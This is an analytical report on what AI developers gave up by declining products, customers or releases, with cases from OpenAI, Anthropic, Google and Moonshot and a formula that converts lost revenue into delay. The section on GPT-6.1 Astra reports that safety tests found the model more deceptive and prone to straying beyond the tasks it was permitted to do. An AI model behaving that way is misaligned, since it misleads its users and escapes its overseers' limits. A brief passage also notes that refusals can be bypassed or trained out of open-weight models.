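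Adult mode would not strictly have broken either statement, because both were about animated characters like Ani and the planned product would have offered only text. But Altman had named sexual content as an easy way to grow that went against users' interests, and two months later he was planning to sell it. The interview is evidence that he thought sexual content would attract people, but he gave no figures, so it doesn't show how much income OpenAI had forgone by leaving it out.

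### From announcement to shelving

Altman announced on X on 14 October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*, he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health risks, and that better tools now allowed it to "treat adult users like adults". An update due within weeks would also let people choose a more human-like personality for the chatbot.

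Many people objected. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT and doubted that OpenAI could keep minors away from the erotica (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Altman responded the next day that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared erotica to R-rated films, which society restricts by age rather than bans, and said OpenAI would still block content that harms other people and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

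In November Google released a Gemini model that beat OpenAI's models on standard tests. On 2 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Fortune (2025) reports that he called it "a critical time for ChatGPT" and said the company would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve the chatbot. According to PPC Land, the other delayed projects were AI agents for health and shopping and a personal assistant called Pulse.

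Adult mode is not on that list, so the memo may not be the reason the feature missed its December date. OpenAI also had a technical reason to wait, because it did not begin rolling out its system for estimating users' ages across ChatGPT until 20 January 2026.

The new target was the first quarter of 2026. In early March an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was delaying the launch again to work on "higher priority" improvements, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and proactive. The spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month the company was still going ahead with the plan, according to Futurism.

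On 25 March, the same week OpenAI announced it would close Sora, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper it first wanted long-term research on how sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people. The company had little hard data on either, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

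OpenAI withdrew adult mode after announcing it and has set no new date, so it counts as dropped for now, though OpenAI describes this as a postponement. ChatGPT was still refusing requests for explicit material in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column.

Since then, OpenAI's visible work in this area has been on restrictions for teenagers. In August it began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, a version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested this version and found that some of the promised protections did not work (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

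### How age prediction works

OpenAI asks for a date of birth when people create an account, but a 15-year-old can easily lie. It therefore uses a second AI model to estimate whether the account holder is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists several clues the model uses, including the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, changes in use over time and the stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people discuss. Someone who opened an account last month, is inactive during school hours and asks about algebra homework is more likely to be a teenager than someone who has asked about mortgages for three years.

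ChatGPT applies the teenage restrictions if the model classifies a user as probably a minor, or if OpenAI is unsure. An adult restricted by mistake can take a live selfie or, in some countries, upload an identity document to prove their age. Persona, an outside company, checks the selfie or document and passes the result to OpenAI.

The system can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. Such a model typically estimates the probability that each account belongs to a minor, and the developer chooses how high that probability must be before the restrictions apply. Lowering the cutoff catches more teenagers but also restricts more adults, so OpenAI can reduce both errors only by improving the model.

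The Wall Street Journal found that the system at times mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, so that error rate would have given about 12 million minors access to adult mode. Even a 1 percent error rate would have let in a million. The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, puts the overall error rate at about 10 percent.

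Most of those 12 million would probably not have looked for erotica. But if one in ten had tried it, OpenAI would have been providing sexual content to 1.2 million minors. One in ten is the share of young British adults who told Autonomy's researchers that they had been intimate with an AI companion.

OpenAI could have tightened the cutoff. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, roughly 800 million of them adults. If a stricter cutoff had wrongly restricted another 5 percent of those adults, 40 million more people would have had to prove their age or accept a chatbot designed for teenagers. OpenAI would also have lost advertising income, because it shows no ads to accounts it treats as belonging to minors.

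OpenAI said that the system performs as well as the industry standard and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. That defence is reasonable for a system that decides who sees milder answers about dieting, but much weaker for one that decides who can have sexual conversations, because each error could harm a child and lead to a lawsuit.

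The Next Web reports that OpenAI relied on age prediction instead of firm identity checks. OpenAI could have required an identity document from everyone who wanted erotica, and errors in age prediction would then have mattered far less. Some teenagers would have borrowed a parent's passport, but surely fewer than 12 million. Many adults would also have hesitated to show a passport before reading erotica, so a safer adult mode would have been a smaller business.

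### The objections of advisers, staff and investors

Hours before Altman's post announcing erotica for adults, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers in fields such as mental health and child development. The council would advise on healthy interactions with AI, while the company would "remain responsible for the decisions we make", according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

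The council unanimously opposed adult mode when OpenAI briefed it in January 2026. Its members argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get past the age checks. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead regardless.

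Some employees shared these worries and also feared that people would use adult mode compulsively, drift towards more extreme material and neglect their relationships with other people. Others could not see what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity.

Ryan Beiermeister, the executive in charge of product policy, also opposed the plan, and OpenAI dismissed her in early 2026. The company says it dismissed her over an allegation of discrimination, not because of her objections. Beiermeister calls the allegation "absolutely false", according to TechRadar. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

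Adult mode was also technically difficult. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid explicit sexual content, a broad rule that a model can learn fairly reliably. Adult mode needed a much finer distinction, because a scene between consenting adults and an illegal one can use many of the same words. The Next Web reports that when engineers trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which the filters did not always catch.

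Investors mainly objected that the product wasn't worth the trouble. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for something with "relatively small upside", according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images had begun only weeks before, and TechSpot connects the investors' concern to it and to the lawsuits OpenAI already faced over users' suicides.

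### The case for treating adults as adults

OpenAI's argument starts from the fact that erotic fiction is legal and popular. Booksellers sell it without asking whether it is good for the reader, and few people would want a word processor that wouldn't save a love scene. Altman argued that as AI becomes more important in people's lives, letting adults use it as they choose is part of OpenAI's mission.

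There is also a safety argument for adult mode, since people who want sexual content from AI can already get it, often from companies that take fewer precautions. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told NPR in 2024 that it was better for OpenAI to offer legal porn "with safety in mind" than for people to get it from open models without safeguards. Adult mode would also have excluded images, voice and video at launch. Tiffany Li, a law professor who was generally wary of the idea, told NPR that abuse through text is less direct and invasive than abuse through images, though criminals might use erotic text in romance scams.

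This case is strong for stories but weaker for relationships. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote after Altman's announcement that people often confuse AI erotica with AI romance, and that romance worried her more because it could leave users vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot that remembers them and says it desires them is in a different position from someone who asks for the story on the train and can then close the window, especially if the developer can change the chatbot's personality or raise the price.

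Most of the council's concerns were about this second kind of attachment. OpenAI could have addressed some of them by permitting explicit fiction while blocking romantic role-play, but Altman had announced erotica alongside a chatbot that could act like a friend. The advisers feared that combination most, but it would probably also have attracted more subscribers.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind twice

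OpenAI's belief in user freedom helps explain why it considered erotica. It had raised the idea in 2024, when it had less reason to worry about competitors. But that belief doesn't explain why Altman promised a launch within about two months, before OpenAI had a reliable way to identify adults, and without warning many of the people who would have to build the product.

Pressure for growth better explains the haste. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) notes that OpenAI was losing money and had to justify a $500 billion valuation. Zilan Qian, an Oxford researcher who studies romantic chatbots, predicted in the article that erotic content would "bring them quick money". Qian's research found about 29 million active users of chatbots built for romance or sex, excluding Character.AI and people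 who use general assistants that way.

Altman may also have waited for the veto of a California bill, though the timing may have been a coincidence. The day before his post, the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering minors chatbots that could foreseeably have erotic conversations with them. Because OpenAI's age predictor made frequent mistakes, the bill might have forced the company to choose between adult mode and its teenage users in California.

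The reasons OpenAI gave for dropping the plan are true, but they don't explain what changed. It had no long-term research on sexual chatbots in October either. Competing priorities probably contributed, since OpenAI was cutting side projects to concentrate on ChatGPT and coding, and adult mode mainly needed engineers and managers' attention. A shortage of chips is a poor explanation, because adult mode would have produced only text, which takes far less compute than Sora's videos.

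Fear of liability grew in the meantime. When Altman announced the plan, OpenAI already faced a lawsuit from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. By March it faced at least eight suits over users' deaths and had told investors they were among the main risks to its business. Such a suit would have been much harder to defend if ChatGPT had also had sexual conversations with a teenager.

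The available evidence suggests that OpenAI ended the plan more for commercial reasons than on principle. When the council unanimously objected in January, OpenAI still intended to continue. It gave up after investors questioned the product's value and the company had begun dropping other side projects. The ethical objections contributed by helping to make adult mode look risky to investors. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to two newspapers and who may exaggerate their own side's influence.

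### What the plan was worth

OpenAI never published a forecast for adult mode, but a rough calculation supports the investors' view. If adult mode had persuaded 1.5 million people to start paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have taken in $360 million a year, about 1 percent of the $35 billion it projected for 2026. That many new subscribers, equivalent to about 5 percent of the users Qian counted, would have been a generous result, since Grok had only 1.9 million subscribers for all its features combined. To reach 10 percent of its projection, OpenAI would have needed almost 15 million new subscribers.

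Text is cheap to generate, so much of the $360 million could have been profit after paying for age checks, moderation and legal advice. Some existing subscribers might also have stayed longer. But OpenAI was trying to win business customers from Anthropic, and losing 1 percent of its other sales would have cancelled the gain. Payment companies can also cause problems. O'Brien reports that Civitai, a site for AI-generated art that had allowed sexual images from the start, blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025 under pressure from credit card processors and others, and that its users became less active.

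Dropping adult mode therefore probably did OpenAI little harm on balance, and the company may even have benefited. It could have avoided some of the harm by deciding earlier. Between October and March it paid engineers to work on the feature, fell out with its advisers and received months of bad publicity, all without selling anything.

The prospect of a 1 percent gain was evidently enough for Altman to announce a product he had recently described as a temptation, but not enough to overcome the objections to it. Advertising also had critics, and OpenAI postponed it in the December memo, but later went ahead and by the end of August was earning money from ads at an annual rate of $1 billion. Adult mode would have needed more than 4 million new subscribers to match that.

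## What happened when developers held back their main models or refused large customers?

Anthropic and Google each had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both kept their chatbots from the general public, lost the early lead, and needed two to three years to recover. Refusals since then have done less visible damage. Anthropic turned away Chinese-controlled companies in 2025 and rejected the Pentagon's contract terms in 2026, yet its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved a flagship model and Anthropic paused new releases. It is too early to judge the effects of either decision.

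### Claude before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew that releasing it could make the company famous and rich, but he chose to keep testing it internally, according to Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, after a delay of a little over six months.

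Amodei has since said that he feared starting an arms race. NDTV reports that he told a podcast an early release could have pushed other companies to rush out their own models without proper safety checks. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

It is hard to say how much money delaying Claude's release cost Anthropic. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, before anyone could buy Claude. Anthropic's 2023 revenue was about 2 percent of OpenAI's run-rate, but the delay explains only part of that gap. A company of 50 people would have struggled to find the compute to serve that many users. Anthropic was also slow to pursue consumers even when it no longer had a safety reason to wait. It started selling Claude to businesses months before it opened a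 chatbot website to the public in July 2023.

The delay is still one of the clearer cases of a developer acting on principle, because neither commercial focus nor fear of lawsuits explains it well. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so Amodei didn't know how much he was giving up. Most of the evidence about his motives also comes from Amodei himself, whose company benefits from a reputation for restraint. The delay postponed the race by only about three months, because OpenAI started it anyway.

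Anthropic recovered by selling to businesses. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, figures that Anthropic and OpenAI had given investors showed Anthropic ahead in sales of metered access to its models, by $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. By then Claude had been on sale for more than two years. Anthropic has never caught up with ChatGPT in the consumer market, which ChatGPT's early launch opened up.

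### Google's LaMDA and Imagen

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* (Thoppilan et al., 2022) reports that making the model larger improved its conversation much more than its safety and accuracy. Training it on people's ratings of its answers and letting it look up facts helped, but it still fell short of human standards. From August 2022, Google let small groups try a restricted version.

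Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because its reputation was at stake, CNBC reported. People expect Google's answers to be true, and a chatbot that invented facts might have made them trust its search engine less, so Google had a business reason as well as an ethical one to be cautious. It also had little commercial reason to hurry, because a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for the ads that run beside search results.

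Google lost two leading engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, by holding back LaMDA, which they had helped build and wanted to release. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the company's technology and bring them back. That figure overstates the cost of withholding LaMDA because part of it was for what they had built since leaving and for Shazeer's future work on Gemini.

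In March 2023, 22 months after first demonstrating LaMDA, Google released Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of the model. A February ad for Bard had included a factual error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. The loss came from rushing, but Google might not have rushed if it had launched a chatbot earlier.

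Google's revenue from search advertising, its main source of income, rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023, according to Alphabet's accounts. By November 2025, Google had overtaken OpenAI on standard tests. Few companies could have waited so long, because few have a business of that size to support them in the meantime.

Google withheld its image generator, Imagen, because its researchers feared misuse and harmful stereotypes. Google had trained the model partly on unfiltered images from the web, including pornography and racist material. Saharia and colleagues (2022) reported in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that human judges preferred Imagen's pictures to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but they released neither the code nor a public demonstration. Midjourney and OpenAI opened their generators to the public within months, while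 Google began offering Imagen to business customers in 2023.

Google gave up little revenue for a company its size. Even if it had earned all of the $200 million that Sacra estimates Midjourney made in 2023, Alphabet's revenue of $307 billion would have been less than 0.1 percent higher. Google also had no lasting trouble attracting people who wanted pictures, as Nano Banana's success in 2025 showed.

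### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025 Anthropic, which already restricted customers inside China, stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Anthropic argued that foreign subsidiaries could pass its technology to China's military.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". In a February 2026 statement that NDTV quotes, Amodei put it at "several hundred million dollars". Neither said what period the estimate covered. If the loss was $200 million to $300 million a year, it equalled 4 to 7 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which is probably much more than advertising or companions would have added.

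The loss is not visible in Anthropic's total revenue, which rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $2 billion in the fourth, the first full quarter under the ban. Anthropic's other customers have since increased their spending enormously, and the banned companies might have done the same. If they had kept a 5 percent share of Anthropic's sales, their business would be worth about $2.5 billion in 2026. That figure is probably too high, because Chinese companies can choose cheaper domestic models.

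The ban also served Anthropic's interests. Customers can use Claude's answers to train a competing model, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic mentioned this danger when it announced the policy. The ban had political value too. In a statement defending its record on American leadership in AI, Anthropic cites the lost revenue and describes itself as the only frontier developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies.

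Some refused customers may still be buying. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). The estimate covers violations of every kind, so the share from banned companies could be small. Still, the total suggests that strictly enforcing all its rules would cost Anthropic more than the executive estimated for the ban.

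### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had supplied the US military since June 2024 and was willing to continue, but its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

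In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February, declining to allow two uses of Claude. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump had also told all federal agencies to stop using them.

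The contract was worth about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, according to a Bloomberg estimate in Fortune, or half that if spread over two years. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because it barred defence contractors from using Claude in their government work. A maker of aircraft parts, for example, could still have used Claude for its payroll, but it might have dropped Claude altogether to avoid keeping the two uses separate.

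Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated the possible losses in court filings. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* reports that Pentagon work accounted for hundreds of millions of dollars of expected 2026 revenue, and that the total loss could reach "multiple billions". Rao thought Anthropic might lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon's approval, according to domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*. He had a reason to emphasise the danger, because a company asking a court to quickly block a government order must show that it faces serious harm.

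The Pentagon has carried out much of its threat. In a post that Fortune cites, it claimed that by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation. According to Kahn, the company told investors in August 2025 that it might take in as much as $26 billion in 2026. It passed that figure within nine months.

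The refusal clearly didn't make customers leave in large numbers. Dina reports that about 950 customers were paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year in autumn 2025, and more than 11,900 were a year later. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether revenue would have been a few billion dollars higher without the dispute.

Investors stayed as well, although some disliked Amodei's hard line. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Anthropic's valuation still rose from $380 billion in February to about $965 billion in a funding round at the end of May, according to Particle News.

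Nolan reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two of the three judges accepted the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

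The dispute may also have made other officials more hostile to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 lists the supply chain designation, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a possible return of export controls among its risks. This kind of cost is easy to miss in a revenue table and could last longer than the lost contract.

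### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its most capable new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was much better than earlier models at hacking into computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Most customers waited about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

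Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter that contained those two months. Customers could still use good older Claude models, and Anthropic was short of chips, so it might have had trouble serving a popular new model anyway. The shortage reduced what the delay cost Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the company chose the Glasswing organisations.

Mythos Preview's lead over rivals may have helped too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A developer with a seven-month lead can delay a release by two months and still be first. But the lead may have been shorter outside hacking, in the tasks that most customers pay for.

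### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Companies tend to refuse business when refusing costs them little, so their own decisions are a biased sample of what refusal costs. The US government prompted a partial exception on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. They returned on 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

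The withdrawal lasted 19 days, all in the second quarter. Around the start of June, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $2.4 billion every 19 days. If customers had taken a tenth of that spending elsewhere, the quarter's revenue would have been about 2 percent lower, which is too small to notice when revenue was more than doubling.

Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, after the models had returned. Price cuts and discounts explain some of the slowdown. Customers who switched during the withdrawal may also have stayed away, but Nolan doesn't link the slowdown to the withdrawal when describing the results. According to the Lawfare analysis, OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Some customers may therefore have found it hard to switch to an equally new model.

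The test was also milder than it sounds. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days on sale, so hardly any customers had built their work around it, and older versions of Claude stayed available. A company that lost a product its customers had used for a year would probably suffer far more.

The withdrawal's effect on investors' expectations was easier to see. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modelled Anthropic's prospects during the withdrawal and again after it ended. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value 90 days after a share sale rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion once the models returned, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It also moved its central forecast for the share sale from December to November 2026, and Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest the withdrawal mainly made bad outcomes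 more likely and that most of the damage was temporary.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with less hacking skill

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reduced a model's hacking ability but still sold the model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent.

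Developers more often train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the skill, and users can sometimes get the model to use it. The problem is worse for an open-weight model like Kimi, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. A model trained without the material has to work out an attack from its general knowledge of software. Judging by its 81 percent score, Kimi K3.1 Pro can often do that, so Moonshot gave up only about a tenth of the model's measured hacking ability.

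The change has not visibly hurt Moonshot's standing. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by 3 December the model led all open-weight models on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The loss might matter more to security companies that use AI to test their clients' defences, but six weeks is too short to see whether they have gone elsewhere, and there are no sales figures to check.

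### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It shelved the model in late September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it had permission to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

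OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. A business that lets an AI agent work on its accounts doesn't want one that lies about what it has done or opens files it was told to leave alone. OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing the model, so we can learn little from the decision about how much income it would give up for safety alone.

OpenAI went without a new flagship for two to seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Artificial Analysis ranked that model second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have ranked first in October is unknown. OpenAI kept selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra and has published no separate revenue figures for those weeks. The effect on its income is too recent to judge and may be too small to ever detect.

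### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Existing models remain on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

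According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the six-week delay, which Amodei said was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security and related work, having already moved dozens. These transfers could slow development for longer than the training delay, because at least the earlier ones have no end date.

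Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't panic, but one morning's trading in a company that had been public for 11 days is weak evidence that they liked the pause. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have moved the price.

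The release pause has probably cost almost nothing so far. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, the top-ranked model, earlier in November. In late 2025 Amodei told Kahn that the company released a new model every three or four months. On that schedule, customers would not have expected another until February or March 2027. The pause will therefore reduce sales only if it lasts beyond then or a rival overtakes Fable 5.2 sooner.

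The training delay may also do Anthropic little harm, because smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. They consider the measures a step in the right direction but inadequate, and would prefer that AI research and development halt while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If their estimate is right, Anthropic is giving up very little of its lead, and Amodei would have to extend the pause for it to really test how much the company can give up.

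## How large was the penalty in money and in time?

In 2025 and 2026, declining a product probably set a frontier developer back by about two weeks at most. That is roughly how long a company growing as fast as Anthropic or OpenAI takes to add as much revenue as rivals earned from the product. The setback could be much longer if declining the product also slowed the developer's growth, which the published accounts don't rule out.

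### The cases side by side

A seller's revenue means little unless it is compared with the refusing company's revenue in the same year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and will probably be about $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion a year in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and the company has projected $35 billion for 2026.

The broadest figure for companion apps comes from the app-tracking firm Appfigures, which expected them to take in more than $120 million in 2025, according to Appetizer Mobile (2025). For video, a useful comparison is Synthesia, a London company with about $140 million in yearly revenue in January 2026, according to Stanciuc.

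| Product or customers refused | Who refused | What sellers earned | Share of the refuser's revenue that year | Costs avoided | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | Anthropic | $200–500 million (Midjourney, 2025) | 4–11% | Chips and staff for a second kind of model | Low: estimates of Midjourney's sales conflict |
| Video generation | Anthropic | $140 million (Synthesia, 2025) | 3% | Very heavy use of chips | Low: one specialist among several |
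| Video generation | OpenAI, from March 2026 | $2.1 million (Sora app, lifetime) | Under 0.01% | Roughly $1 million a day | Medium: leaves out subscriptions |
| Advertising | Anthropic | $900 million (OpenAI, 2026) | 2% | Loss of users' trust; few chips | Medium: partly a projection |
| Voice cloning for the public | OpenAI | $700 million a year (ElevenLabs, late 2026) | 2% | Political trouble over scams; few chips | Medium: includes other products |
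| AI companions | Anthropic | $120 million (companion apps) to $365 million (growth in X and Grok subscriptions), 2025 | 3–8% | Lawsuits and investigations | Low: no seller reports companions separately |
| Erotica | OpenAI | At most $365 million (growth in X and Grok subscriptions, 2025) | 3% | Age checks; lawsuits over minors | Low: a ceiling |
| Sales to Chinese-controlled companies | Anthropic | $200–300 million (Anthropic's estimate) | 4–7% | Some risk of rivals copying Claude | Low: period unstated |
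| Military work without limits on use | Anthropic | Hundreds of millions (Anthropic's forecast for 2026) | Up to 2% | None obvious; the dispute added costs | Low: excludes lost contractors |

Going without an image generator was a much bigger risk for Anthropic when it was small. Latka lists a Forbes figure of $300 million for Midjourney's revenue in 2024, equal to 78 percent of Anthropic's revenue that year. If Midjourney takes in $500 million in 2026, that will equal 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

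### Why a seller's revenue is a poor measure of the loss

Most of the figures overstate the loss because a newcomer would have won only part of the market. Even Midjourney, which has sold pictures since 2022, faces stronger competition, and its founder, David Holz, may have to accept venture capital after years without it, McEvoy writes in The Information. If Anthropic had won sales equal to a fifth of the highest estimate of Midjourney's 2025 sales, it would have earned $100 million. That is 2 percent of its own revenue that year, compared with the 11 percent in the table.

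A specialist may also earn more because a large rival stays out of the market. OpenAI planned to charge about a sixth of ElevenLabs' price for a copied voice, so its entry would probably have forced ElevenLabs to cut prices. OpenAI could then have taken half the customers and still brought in much less than half of ElevenLabs' current revenue.

But a specialist's sales can also understate the loss, because a single feature can help to sell a whole subscription. Customers who each spend less than $100,000 a year supplied 26 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. If an image generator had increased the number of these customers by a tenth, and the new ones had spent as much as the others, Anthropic's revenue would have been 2.6 percent higher. That is more than twice what all of Midjourney's sales would add in 2026. An increase of that size would require about 4 million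 new paying customers, which is a lot, but ChatGPT's image launch brought 100 million sign-ups in a week.

### Converting money into time

A company that grows very quickly makes up a small loss of revenue within days. How long this takes depends on the company's growth rate and on how much revenue the declined product would have added.

Suppose a developer's yearly revenue is R today and multiplies by g every year. After t years it is R × gᵗ. With the declined product, revenue would always have been higher by a fraction x, so after t years it would have been (1 + x) × R × gᵗ. Without the product, the developer reaches that same level d years later, when

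R × gᵗ⁺ᵈ = (1 + x) × R × gᵗ

Dividing both sides by R × gᵗ leaves gᵈ = 1 + x. Taking logarithms gives d × ln(g) = ln(1 + x), and therefore

d = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

If a company's revenue doubles every year and it declines a product that would have doubled its revenue, then g is 2, x is 1, and the delay is one year, as expected. The delay doesn't depend on the starting revenue or the date, so the developer stays the same number of days behind as long as its growth rate holds.

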